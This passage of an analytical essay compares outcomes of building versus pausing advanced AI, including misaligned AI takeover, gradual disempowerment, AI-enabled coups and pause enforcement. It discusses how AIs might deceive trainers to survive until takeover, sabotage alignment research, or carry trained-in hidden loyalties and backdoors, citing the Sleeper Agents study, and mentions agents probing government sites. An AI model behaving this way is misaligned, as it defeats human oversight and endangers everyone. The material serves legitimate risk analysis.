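This helps with judging a single threat, but Hopster notes the objection that a precautionary rule becomes too sensitive to where the threshold lies and ignores all differences in probability above it. He answers that his version takes account of all the evidence, and he wants the strength of a precaution to match the plausibility of the threat. Leximin has no such adjustment, so an outcome that barely passes the threshold has as much influence as one that is almost certain.

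In an example with invented numbers, Pettigrew shows that the worst outcome can depend on how improbable an outcome must be before we ignore it. He gives extinction within a century a chance of one in a thousand and the long miserable future one in a billion. With a threshold of one in a million, the miserable future is ignored and extinction is again the worst outcome. At one in ten billion, the miserable future counts and becomes the worst outcome, so an option that can lead to it ranks below one that can't. The same standard has to apply to building and pausing, so anyone who counts a hell that building might cause, despite slight evidence for it, must also count one that an enforced pause might cause if the evidence is just as slight.

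## A misaligned AI takeover that people survive

In the four-state example, the second-worst outcome of building AI is a partial takeover by a misaligned AI, which some or all people survive. This could range from a few thousand people held captive to eight billion living comfortably but no longer deciding anything.

| Outcome | What happens to people | Is it a partial takeover? |
|---|---|---|
| Captive remnant | Most people die, and the AI keeps a small group alive | Yes |
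| Powerless survival | Nearly everyone lives, but people have no say in anything important | Yes |
| Divided control | AI systems hold some territory or resources, and people govern the rest | Only if the AI systems hold much of the world |
| Slow loss of influence | People and institutions hand over decisions step by step, and nobody seizes anything | Only if AI systems end up in control, with goals nobody intended |

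The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt defines takeover more narrowly in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), counting only cases where misaligned AIs seize effectively all power. This excludes divided control, which may not last anyway. Greenblatt points out that AIs without total dominance have more reason to kill people, because people still threaten them a little, and that failed takeover attempts could also kill many people.

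Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI changes them into someone extremely different without their informed consent, for example by rewiring their brains to approve of it. People who agree to uploading, in which the AI scans their brains and runs them as software, still count as alive.

### Why a victorious AI might kill people or spare them

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) expects that an AI completely indifferent to people and other living things would kill everyone. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but you are made of atoms it can use for something else. Plants and animals contain energy that the AI could use to think faster or launch space probes sooner, and if it surrounded the sun with energy collectors, the Earth would freeze. Asteroids and other stars hold far more energy, but an indifferent AI could take that energy and still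 have no reason to spare the Earth. People who have just built one superintelligence might also build a rival, and killing them could be easier for the AI than watching them forever.

People haven't killed all the cows, but Soares thinks that is because nobody can yet turn a cow's parts into something more useful than a cow. The number of horses fell sharply once cars replaced them, and horses remain because some people like them.

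The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment that Soares should consider how much an AI would gain by killing humans. He guesses that it would increase the AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Sparing people would mainly delay the AI. Industrial growth at full speed would wreck the climate, and keeping the Earth habitable might slow the AI down by about a month. Even a faint preference about people, for or against them, would outweigh such a small gain. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more on protecting nature or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

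An AI with no concern for people might still spare them in exchange for a reward from someone else. The reward might come from aliens it meets one day who care what happened to the civilization that built it. The exchange could also be acausal, meaning that two parties who never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. For example, humans who kept control of their own AI could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that can't tell whether it is in such a simulation has a small reason to be kind.

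Christiano still thinks a takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He thinks the most likely cause is conflict between powerful AI systems. Growing a few days faster hardly changes the total that the AIs can obtain, but it can give one side in a war a much larger share. A fairly weak AI might also kill many people during the takeover, perhaps by carrying out threats, because it has no safer way to win. Or an AI might have a goal that leaves no room for people, such as turning the whole Earth into a data center.

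Soares answered that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI can quickly gain a decisive advantage. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation of humanity that suits its own tastes, which he counts as killing us. The arguments about acausal deals seem confused to him, though he agrees that an AI might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. Yudkowsky's 2024 post *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* rejects the argument that an AI would spare humans because doing so would take few of its resources. It argues that billionaires usually don't give a stranger a few dollars, even though they could easily afford to.

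This dispute is mostly about what an AI would want after training goes wrong. Christiano thinks preferences form messily, so an AI that grew out of human civilization would probably have some attitude towards it. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care about people even a little, and to keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment. Another commenter suggested that an AI could leave people alone without valuing humans in particular, because it might have learned from human culture to respect the boundaries of existing beings.

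Neither side has evidence about systems that could take over. Even Soares, one of the writers most convinced that building AI would be a disaster, said he wasn't confident that humanity would get nothing, though he hadn't thought much about what happens to the survivors.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people now alive will die on average, with about a 25% chance that everyone does. He calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, but he shows how he reached the numbers.

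He starts with industrial expansion, which could kill people by boiling the oceans or by taking apart the biosphere for energy and materials. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motivation to keep people alive, either because it cares slightly or because of trade. He then allows a 20% chance that a small motivation isn't enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, or it might be racing other AIs and unable to afford one. It might also simply never get around to such a minor goal. The chance that a small motivation exists and is enough is therefore

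$$0.85 \times 0.80 = 0.68,$$

or about 70%. Greenblatt raises this a little, because the AI might care a good deal more than slightly (he puts that at 30%) or might not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance of extinction.

He adds two other causes:

| Cause of death | Effect on people now alive | Chance of extinction |
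|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share die | 15% |
| A desire to kill people or alter them drastically | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | About 25% die on average | 5% |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. This adds another 26 percentage points, so the expected share of people killed is roughly half.

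The result depends heavily on the 85% chance that an AI would care at least a little. One reader of the notes agreed with the reasoning but put that chance at only 10 to 15%, with most of that coming from possible trade with aliens. Using 12.5% in the same formula lowers the chance that a small motivation saves people from about 70% to 10%. A commenter on Soares's post first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered it to about 20%.

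The small amount of resources an AI would need to keep people alive is also a better argument that they would survive than that they would live well. Greenblatt thinks an AI could keep people alive as uploads with about a trillionth of its resources. Keeping their bodies alive in a shelter while it destroys the biosphere would take more, and preserving the Earth would take more still, though probably less than a billionth. An AI that cares only very slightly about people might therefore choose the shelter or the uploads.

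All these figures assume that a takeover has happened. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's pause in September 2026 came after its agents had probed government sites. The incident suggests that AI agents can act against their developers' intentions, as they would have to in a takeover. It doesn't show that they seek lasting power or could keep it against determined governments.

### Losing control without a seizure of power

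*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of the world without any AI trying to take it, and that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and taxes, and advanced AI could end that need.

The process might begin in the economy. As AI systems become cheaper and better than workers, companies replace their staff, and later their managers, whose decisions take too long. Most people then lose their wages, and with them much of their influence over what the economy produces.

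Culture changes as AI systems create more of what people read, watch and discuss. In the past, a culture that kept its members from working or surviving could not last long. That limit disappears once AI does the work, so ideas that harm people can spread more easily, including the idea that everyone should hand more power to AI.

Governments can then become less responsive to their citizens. A state that taxes AI profits instead of wages has little incentive to represent them, and AI can help it influence what they believe. Officials rely on AI to draft and apply the law until human judgment seems like a delay. The state may work efficiently while voters have almost no effect on it.

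These changes reinforce one another. Citizens who contribute nothing to the economy are easier to ignore, and if AI shapes their opinions, they find it harder to organize and demand change. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of control would be global and permanent. It could even end in extinction, because people need land, food and energy that the economy might use for something else. The researchers say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

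### Would people really lose their influence?

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes each step. Even if wages disappear, people will still own the companies and machines and receive the profits. They can have AI systems invest the money, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. As long as people have the money, they also decide which cultural products succeed. People whom AI manipulates badly will visibly do worse, so others will avoid copying them.

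Davidson asks how the American and Chinese leaders and the heads of a few AI companies would lose power if their AI systems were aligned. They could ask an honest AI where events were heading, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. He concludes that a small elite would probably hold power. He guesses that all humans losing control even though technical alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

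Defenders of the argument reply that formal ownership can become meaningless. The British tax authority collects revenue in the king's name, but he has little say in how the government spends it. They add that property rights depend on the state, which may stop protecting people it no longer needs, and that consumers can't steer culture if culture determines what they want. But the example of the king also supports Davidson, because people noticed when English kings were losing their power. Parliament fought Charles I and executed him.

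Competition is a stronger reason for doubt. Suppose two organizations each ask an AI to make them as powerful as possible, but one adds the condition that its human leaders must stay in charge. If that condition makes its AI even slightly less effective, the other organization tends to win. Davidson could answer that leaders may delegate every decision and still own the results, as shareholders do now. That answer works only if the AI continues to act for its owners, so the outcome again depends on how well the AI is aligned.

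In the version Davidson takes most seriously, AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. Many companies sell AI systems that flatter their users, people adopt beliefs that excuse handing over more control, and anyone who refuses falls behind. He doubts that this would last, because over several years, millions of fast AI systems working on alignment would either make progress or be too misaligned to help. In the second case, the AIs might be deliberately sabotaging the work, which is the ordinary takeover threat.

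Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that theories of gradual loss include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down, as if societies would neither notice nor fight back. How people react to AI depends on how they interpret it, just as a rumor that a bank is failing can cause a run on a healthy bank. Jedlička therefore expects social conflict that could change the course of AI, possibly before the most advanced systems exist.

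This objection is strongest for the early stages, when companies still need workers and governments still need soldiers and taxpayers. Strikes and refusals to serve lose their force once AI can do those jobs. People may therefore need to act while they still have influence in order to keep it, and a slow process gives them more time to do so than a sudden takeover would.

### Sudden events and accumulated damage

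*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. Decisive risks involve an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing control, that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Accumulative risks come from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a shock it could otherwise have survived causes an unrecoverable collapse. For example, AI-generated propaganda might damage trust in elections while automation destabilizes the economy and cyberattacks disrupt essential services.

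Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, compares decisive risk to nuclear war, which someone who controls the weapons can start on purpose. She compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Banks can reduce their cash reserves for years without obvious harm, because a bank that runs short can borrow from another. But when reserves across the system are too low, one shock spreads from bank to bank. She concludes that accidents are a poor warning of accumulative risk, since the system absorbs shocks until it is close to the tipping point. She recommends something like the stress tests that central banks use.

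An accumulative catastrophe can happen without a takeover. In gradual disempowerment, AI systems end up running the world, whereas Kasirzadeh's process ends in collapse, possibly with nobody in control. Vredenburgh argues that limiting how capable AI can become doesn't remove accumulative risk, because the danger comes from the widespread use of AI systems in connected institutions. A pause on new development that leaves existing AI in use could therefore still end in such a collapse, though it would make a takeover by superhuman AI less likely.

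Vredenburgh also shows how an evidence threshold can miss accumulated risk. Each release of a slightly better AI system adds very little danger, so a cautious official who judges every release separately may approve them all, even though the same official might reject the series as a whole. Judging whether a takeover is plausible enough to count therefore requires considering the whole policy of building AI.

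### How bad a survivable takeover would be

The four measures of badness give very different results for different kinds of survival:

| Outcome | Harm to people now alive | Total value | Loss of freedom | Irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captive remnant | Nearly as bad as extinction | Nearly as bad as extinction, unless the population recovers | Almost complete | Probably permanent |
| Good lives without control | Small, and some people may be better off than today | Small if only Earth counts, enormous if space counts | No self-government, but perhaps a free private life | Probably permanent |
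| Divided control | Depends on the fighting | Depends on who gains the rest | Limited where people still govern | Perhaps reversible for a time |
| Slow loss of influence | Depends on whether people keep an income | Depends on what AI systems do with the resources | Grows over time | Reversible early, perhaps permanent later |

Greenblatt estimates that half of humanity would die on average, or about four billion people. But that average combines futures in which almost nobody dies with others in which almost everybody does. Someone who cares only about people now alive would prefer a future in which humanity is comfortable but powerless to a severe pandemic, but would consider one with only a few captive survivors worse than nearly any disaster short of extinction.

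How much total value a takeover would destroy largely depends on whether we count only life on Earth. In Pettigrew's long and happy future, ten billion people live on Earth for a billion years. If an AI took everything else but left the Earth in good condition, people could still have that future, and a remnant of ten million would have a thousandth of it. But if people could otherwise have settled the $10^{22}$ star systems that MacAskill and Assadi think are within reach, even a long and happy future on Earth would have almost none of the value that was possible, unless the AI used those systems for something valuable. That is why Greenblatt and Soares both consider a takeover terrible even if nobody dies.

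Freedom is harder to judge, because people can lose all political power and still choose their work, friends and beliefs. There is a separate dispute about whether a human ruler would leave them less private freedom. A few survivors in a shelter would probably have no political power and little private freedom.

Good treatment also might not last. People without power can't enforce any promise the AI makes, so a change in its goals or the end of an alien's payments could make comfortable lives miserable. Vredenburgh argues that if AI systems take so many resources that people live very poorly, this may be as bad as extinction. It could even be worse than extinction. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might harm people as a threat against someone who cares about them. An outcome worse than extinction could break the tie between building and pausing.

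If it is plausible both that a few survivors are held captive and that humanity lives comfortably but without power, these are separate outcomes in the ranking for building advanced AI. Captivity then ranks second-worst, however unlikely it is. Someone who counts only harm to people now alive must therefore compare the pandemic with a takeover that kills nearly everyone, not with a mild one.

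## Extreme concentration of power through AI

Power can concentrate even when AI systems obey perfectly, if only a few people can give them orders, whereas a misaligned takeover requires systems that disobey their makers. In the four-state example, this concentration of power happens in state 3, where alignment works but institutions are weak, and it ranks as the third-worst outcome of building advanced AI. That ranking depends on how long such rule would last and whether a human ruler would treat the world better than a misaligned AI would.

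Power is already distributed unequally. In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar (2025) notes that almost 6 billion people live in countries without free and fair elections and that the three richest men own over a trillion dollars between them. But so far nobody has come close to controlling everything. More than 2 billion people live in electoral democracies, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%.

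### How a small group could take control

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. A general who plans a coup needs soldiers who will follow him, and a president who wants to stay in office illegally needs police, judges and tax collectors. Any of them can refuse, leak the plan or go on strike. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check, even in established democracies.

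Once AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, the most direct way for a head of state to concentrate power is to replace these people with systems that never refuse an order. This could begin without a plot. An army may automate to save money or keep up with a rival, and nobody may think to specify what its systems should do if the commander-in-chief orders them to arrest the legislature.

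AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve their users but acting for someone else when they get the chance. A senior person at an AI company might train such a loyalty into a model, which might pass it on to later models it helps build. If the armed forces then buy robots that run on those models, the robots could pass every security test and still take part in a coup. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behavior. A loyalty that could guide a coup would be harder to build, because the model would have to recognize the right moment without such an obvious cue.

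A group may not need AI with hidden loyalties to seize power if it alone can use the strongest models. If AI speeds up AI research, one project might pull far ahead of the rest, and a handful of its members might decide how to use its best systems. They would have the equivalent of a huge staff of experts in strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design, while the officials who ought to supervise them would have much weaker tools.

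Such a group could take over the existing armed forces or build its own in automated factories. If its leader already holds office, he could instead use AI to weaken courts, elections and the press one at a time.

Power might also concentrate without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines a country where elections continue and the candidate who promises the most generous material benefits wins. Voters are content because they are getting rich, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else hears and believes. This looks like gradual disempowerment to most citizens, but it is closer to the rule by a small elite that Davidson expected, because a few people still direct the AI systems.

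Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that AI companies audit their models for hidden loyalties and give more than one institution access to the best systems, and that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers. These defenses work best before anyone has a large advantage, since, as 80,000 Hours points out, people in authority might remove them once they become inconvenient. Its article says it's unclear how easy the problem is to solve, but that it isn't clearly impossible.

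A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that anyone who attempts such a coup makes it very easy for misaligned AI systems to seize power for themselves. The plotter has to trust the systems to carry out the coup and can't easily use other people to control them at the same time. If the systems then hand over power, that is evidence that alignment works, so a lasting human dictatorship belongs mostly in state 3. In state 2, where alignment works only in part, the same plot might end in an AI takeover.

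### Why the regime might last

Dictatorships have ended in many ways, and advanced AI could make most of them less likely:

| What has ended regimes | What AI could change | What could still go wrong for the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler dies and possible successors fight | The ruler lives much longer, or AI systems go on following the ruler's instructions | The ruler, or a digital copy, has a change of mind |
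| Soldiers, officials or crowds rebel | AI systems do the fighting and policing, and find plots early | The AI systems turn out to be misaligned |
| Later generations abandon the founder's aims | AI systems store the aims exactly and correct any drift | The aims give no clear answer in a new situation |
| A foreign power wins a war or grows faster | A lead in AI becomes a lasting military advantage | Rivals have AI that is just as good |

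AI could greatly increase a government's power to police its people. Secret police have always had to choose whom to watch, because watching people takes staff. AI systems could read every message and monitor every camera. They also wouldn't refuse an order to shoot into a crowd because their relatives were in it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, make the fullest case that a regime could become permanent. They use AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, for what is here called advanced AI, and their argument has three steps:

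1. AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values without losing any information, with the kind of exact copies and backups that MacAskill and Assadi describe. The meaning of a written rule can still become unclear, so an institution might also store a mind that understands the rule, consult it when a hard case arises, and then restore it to its original state before its views can change.
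2. An institution made of AGI systems could pursue those values faithfully. If one system began to drift, others could notice and reset it. The institution would stop only if something outside stopped it, or if its own values told it to.
3. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

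These claims concern what would be feasible, not what people will choose to do. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his argument that this century may be the most important in history. He describes his main discussion of it as hand-wavy and says he had only some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel to support it, not an in-depth technical report. Riedel later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-In*, which fills much of that gap, although its arguments still concern machines that nobody has built.

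The third step assumes that most of the world's power is already in one place. Someone who seized a single country would still have to defeat the other powers, outgrow them or make a deal with them, and any that had comparable AI could resist. A coup is therefore much more dangerous in a country with a long lead in AI than elsewhere.

The ruler's aims may also change, and an AI that obeys the ruler's current wishes would then act differently. Such an AI could keep one person in power for a very long time without keeping that person's policies the same. The ruler could fix the aims forever only by ordering the AI to ignore any later change of mind, and someone who has just gained unlimited power may not want to give up part of it. If a group rules together, its members can also quarrel.

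### Davidson's case against the human ruler

A misaligned AI with the same hold on power might be better or worse than a dictator. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He calls it a rough research note and has limited confidence in its methods.

Davidson first compares ordinary people with ordinary AI systems. People fall far short of their own moral standards, whereas he finds current models patient, honest and unselfish. He attributes the difference to what each has gained from behaving badly. Selfishness and cruelty often helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and people still benefit from selfish behavior that nobody notices. Developers can watch an AI system throughout training, inspect some of its thinking and reward only good conduct. They will sometimes reward bad conduct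 by mistake, especially once models become good at making poor work look finished. Even so, Davidson expects training to push AI systems towards kindness far more consistently than evolution or upbringing pushed humans.

Davidson admits that future training weakens this comparison. Developers are running out of internet text, so models may do most of their later training in automated environments, where a program scores them on writing software, playing games or doing AI research. That could produce a drive to finish tasks, use resources efficiently and keep to the schedule, with little concern for anyone. An AI with such drives might fill the future with activity that is worth almost nothing to people. Davidson still expects it to care somewhat about being helpful and honest, and so to create a good deal of value. He suggests training software agents in simulated companies, where they would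 sometimes be graded on how they treated colleagues and customers. His description of models as nice also dates from 2025, before OpenAI's agents probed government sites.

Another reason to fear a human ruler is cruelty, since people sometimes hurt others out of sadism or revenge. An AI with strange goals would have no such motive, and developers will try not to train one into it. Davidson connects such cruelty with s-risks.

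Davidson also thinks a human ruler would be more likely than an AI to make a disastrous mistake. A world ruler might have to respond to threats from other powerful agents, or to a new technology that lets almost anyone destroy civilization. An AI able to seize the world would presumably be clever enough to avoid stupid errors in such cases. Davidson calls this difference "a very big deal", but says a human who followed AI advice could do equally well. The difference matters less here because anyone who took power with the help of AI would have excellent advice available, and the danger is that they would ignore it.

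### How seizing power changes the comparison

A comparison of human and AI rulers should compare a human who tried to take over the world with an AI that tried to. Most people would never try, and perhaps most AI systems wouldn't either, so neither ruler would be a random member of its kind.

Davidson illustrates the problem with two bell curves, one showing how good human values are and the other how good AI values are. The AI curve has a better average but is wider, because we know much less about what values future systems will have. A line marks how bad an agent's values must be before it seizes power. Since only agents on the bad side of the line take over, AIs that seize power could have worse values than humans who do, even if AI values are better on average.

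Some invented numbers make this concrete. Let human values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and AI values a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, with higher numbers meaning better values. Suppose that only agents below −1 seize power. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of everything below a cutoff $c$ is

$$\mu - \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{c - \mu}{\sigma},$$

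where $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$ and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the curve that lies below $z$. For humans, $z = -1$, and the average usurper scores

$$0 - 1 \times \frac{0.2420}{0.1587} \approx -1.53.$$

For AI, $z = -0.75$, and the average is

$$0.5 - 2 \times \frac{0.3011}{0.2266} \approx -2.16.$$

The average AI is better than the average human, but the average AI that seizes power is worse than the average human who does.

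The result depends on AI values varying widely. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2, the average AI usurper scores −1.44, slightly better than the human. The two are equally bad when the standard deviation is about 1.13. A large part of the dispute is therefore about how strange AI goals might be. Davidson doubts that they would be very strange, because he thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both people and AI systems learn.

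In a discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that neural networks trained by trial and error often learn goals quite different from the intended ones. Another replied that such cases show that an AI may not want what we trained it to want, which is different from wanting something people couldn't describe. The first commenter accepted the distinction and still expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to put into human terms, but admitted having no strong evidence for this.

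### Failed restraint or bad goals

Davidson says that whether an agent seizes power depends mostly on its restraint, meaning its willingness to cooperate, obey the law and respect other people's freedom and property. Its long-term goals matter less, because an agent that cares only about results has a reason to seize power whatever results it wants. Power would help it to end poverty as much as to build monuments to itself. This is why Davidson says the graph's cutoff line isn't quite the right way to think about who would seize power.

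Developers try to give AI systems both restraint and good goals. An AI takeover would be strong evidence that they failed to instill restraint, but only moderate evidence that they failed to instill good goals. Some alignment researchers think restraint is harder to instill, because accepting correction conflicts with pursuing almost any goal. If they are right, an AI could seize power and still have roughly the goals its developers intended.

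The invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a share $w$ of takeovers come from agents with values below −1, while the rest come from agents with ordinary values whose restraint failed. The average AI usurper then scores

$$-2.16w + 0.5(1 - w),$$

and the average human usurper scores $-1.53w$. The AI is better if $w$ is below about 44%. When restraint alone decides who takes over, $w$ is zero, and each kind of usurper is as good as the average member of its kind.

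The same reasoning could excuse a human usurper, who might also have decent aims and few scruples. But Davidson thinks humans who seize power are more likely to be bad people, and expects them to have dark triad traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and a lack of empathy). If every human usurper falls below the cutoff, the AI is better on average as long as fewer than about 76% of AI takeovers come from bad values.

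Nobody knows any of these shares. The calculation also treats restraint and goals as unrelated, although a training process that fails to produce one will often fail to produce the other. Davidson thinks that, on balance, learning that a takeover has happened should make us more worried about the AI. But his reply does show that a wide range of possible AI goals isn't enough to prove that the AI would be the worse ruler.

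### The case for preferring a human

Several people in the LessWrong discussion thought the comparison depends on how hard alignment is. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed with Davidson if alignment is easy but not if it is hard. He expected developers to rely more and more on training that rewards results, which he thought would make alignment harder. Another commenter argued that good behavior in training might then tell us little, because a sufficiently capable AI would behave perfectly whatever it wanted, to get a high reward and survive until it could take over. On this view, the average AI doesn't have better values than the average human, so Davidson's argument fails before he considers who seizes power.

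Other critics argued that we understand human values much better than an AI's. Once people have food and safety, most of what they want involves other people, whether love, admiration or fear, so even a selfish ruler has a reason to keep humanity alive. An AI with unintended goals may have no such reason. One reader who went through Davidson's own points concluded, with significant uncertainty, that a human takeover would be better in expectation, and recalled that various people on the forum had previously reached the same view.

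A defender of Davidson answered that history can't settle this, because no human has ever had such power. Even Hitler needed supporters, so he had to protect some people. If he could have replaced anyone on Earth with an AI he liked better, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity. The critic replied that this would still be very different from extinction, because the survivors or their descendants might one day live under a better regime.

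Another reader thought a dictator would do the most harm to whatever he could see. Few people have strong wishes about other galaxies, so people in distant settlements might live well while those near the ruler suffered. This assumes the ruler would let anyone settle there. Another commenter pointed out that a ruler determined to live as long as possible could claim every star as a store of energy.

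A human ruler might also treat people better than past tyrants did. Those tyrants often killed people through greed, fear of being overthrown, or ignorance, as when officials lied about harvests and millions starved. A secure ruler with honest AI advisers would have less reason to rob or terrorize anyone, and could make everyone rich while giving up very little. Davidson partly agrees, since he thinks people with dark triad traits often behave badly because it gets them something. As in Christiano's argument about AI, even a faint preference for treating people well might be enough. But a faint preference for hurting people would be just as easy to satisfy. Comfort doesn't reliably make people examine their morals either, and a ruler who wants flattery can order the AI to provide it.

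I find the critics more convincing on whether people would survive than on whether they would be treated cruelly. A human ruler is more likely than an unaligned AI to want people around, but a cruel ruler may want them around in order to make them suffer.

### Where it belongs in building's ranking

The four measures of badness place a permanent human ruler and a misaligned AI as follows:

| Measure | Which is probably worse | Why |
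|---|---|---|
| Harm to people now alive | AI takeover | Greenblatt expects it to kill about half of them, and most human rulers would want subjects |
| Total value | Disputed | It depends on the goals of whoever takes over |
| Loss of freedom | Human ruler | A ruler usually wants obedience, while an AI may ignore people's private lives |
| Irreversibility | AI takeover | A human ruler or a successor may choose to reform |

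Lasting rule of either kind might be even harder to reverse than the death of all humans, because a regime that kept control of the planet could prevent another civilization from developing. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* puts the chance above 50% that, if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would eventually develop high intelligence and a culture that builds on itself. The Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, which leaves time for this to happen.

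For most readers, then, an ordinary dictatorship stays above the AI takeover, in third place. Someone who cares most about freedom would swap them.

Davidson and his critics mostly argue about averages, however, while under leximin a tolerable dictatorship and a sadistic one are separate outcomes. A cruel ruler could therefore determine the ranking even if most human rulers would be better than most misaligned AIs. The bell curves don't reflect this because their tails have the same shape for humans and AIs, but sadism and revenge could make the bad end of the human curve unusually long.

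Permanent rule by a sadist requires that alignment works, that such a person takes power, that no rival can resist, and that neither the ruler nor any successor relents. That is a lot of conditions, but many cruel people have gained power in the past, so there is better evidence for this outcome than for an AI that wants to torture people for its own sake. Readers who find that evidence strong enough to consider the outcome should rank it as worse than the AI takeover. If the suffering is severe enough, they should also rank it as worse than extinction, which would then no longer be the worst outcome of building advanced AI.

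If the threshold excludes the sadist, the dispute matters less. Human dictatorship and AI takeover are both outcomes of building, so the worse of the two is building's second-worst outcome. If human rule is worse than an AI takeover, it replaces the takeover as second-worst and makes building look worse. Otherwise, the takeover remains second-worst. Davidson's argument could make building look better only if AI values would be fairly good, as he claims, and even then the second-worst outcome would be no better than life under a human dictator.

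## Authoritarian enforcement of a pause

Stopping AI could also produce a dictatorship. In state 3 of the four-state example, institutions can't resist whoever holds a strong instrument of control. A pause creates such an instrument, because governments need inspectors, secrecy laws and police powers to enforce it. How dangerous these become depends on what governments have to control to make a halt last.

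### What a halt has to control

Two detailed plans come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) distinguishes an Off Switch from a Halt. The Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let governments stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and they could build it without using it. The Halt is a worldwide moratorium, perhaps lasting decades, until researchers have good reason to think development can resume without catastrophe.

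*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that focuses on the specialized chips used to train AI systems. A leading model needs thousands of these chips, and most of them come from Taiwan. The largest data centers are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a small city. The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations and compares groups of chips to the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

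| Target | Rule | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| New training runs | None above $10^{24}$ operations, and only approved runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a run in writing and confirm that it uses only permitted techniques |
| Further training of older models | None above $10^{23}$ operations | As above |
| Chips | Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) must be in a declared facility | Inspectors on site, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and possibly remote shutdown |
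| Research | No work that makes general AI much more capable or cheaper to train, and none on better AI chips | Interviews with researchers, records of where they work, and auditors inside high-risk organizations |

Some companies had already passed the ceiling of $10^{24}$ operations by 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times that many. People could keep using existing models, and officials could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

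The United States and China would run the system through an executive council on which each has a veto, and a technical body under the council would write the detailed rules. A government that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection, and the accused state would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But the council would have to approve the inspection unanimously, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own sites, a power smaller states would lack. The two countries would therefore have to check on each other mainly with satellites, spies and whistleblowers.

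A government that broke the rules would normally first face trade sanctions, restrictions on its assets and visa bans. If these failed, or there was no time for them, other members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. They could do the same to a country that never joined, and members would promise not to treat such attacks as aggression. National law would punish individual researchers. A footnote adds that governments might consider making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity.

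### From data centers to people

At first these rules would affect few people directly, because hardly anyone owns 16 H100s. But better algorithms let people train an equally capable model with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. A model that takes $N$ operations today would then take

$$\frac{N}{3^t}$$

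operations after $t$ years. In a little over four years, $10^{22}$ operations would achieve what $10^{24}$ achieve now. Sixteen H100s can do that many in about a week, whereas the original run would take them two years. To keep the same limit on what people can build, inspectors would have to look for clusters of 16 chips now, five or six a year later, and a single chip after about two and a half years. Eventually they would have to watch ordinary computers.

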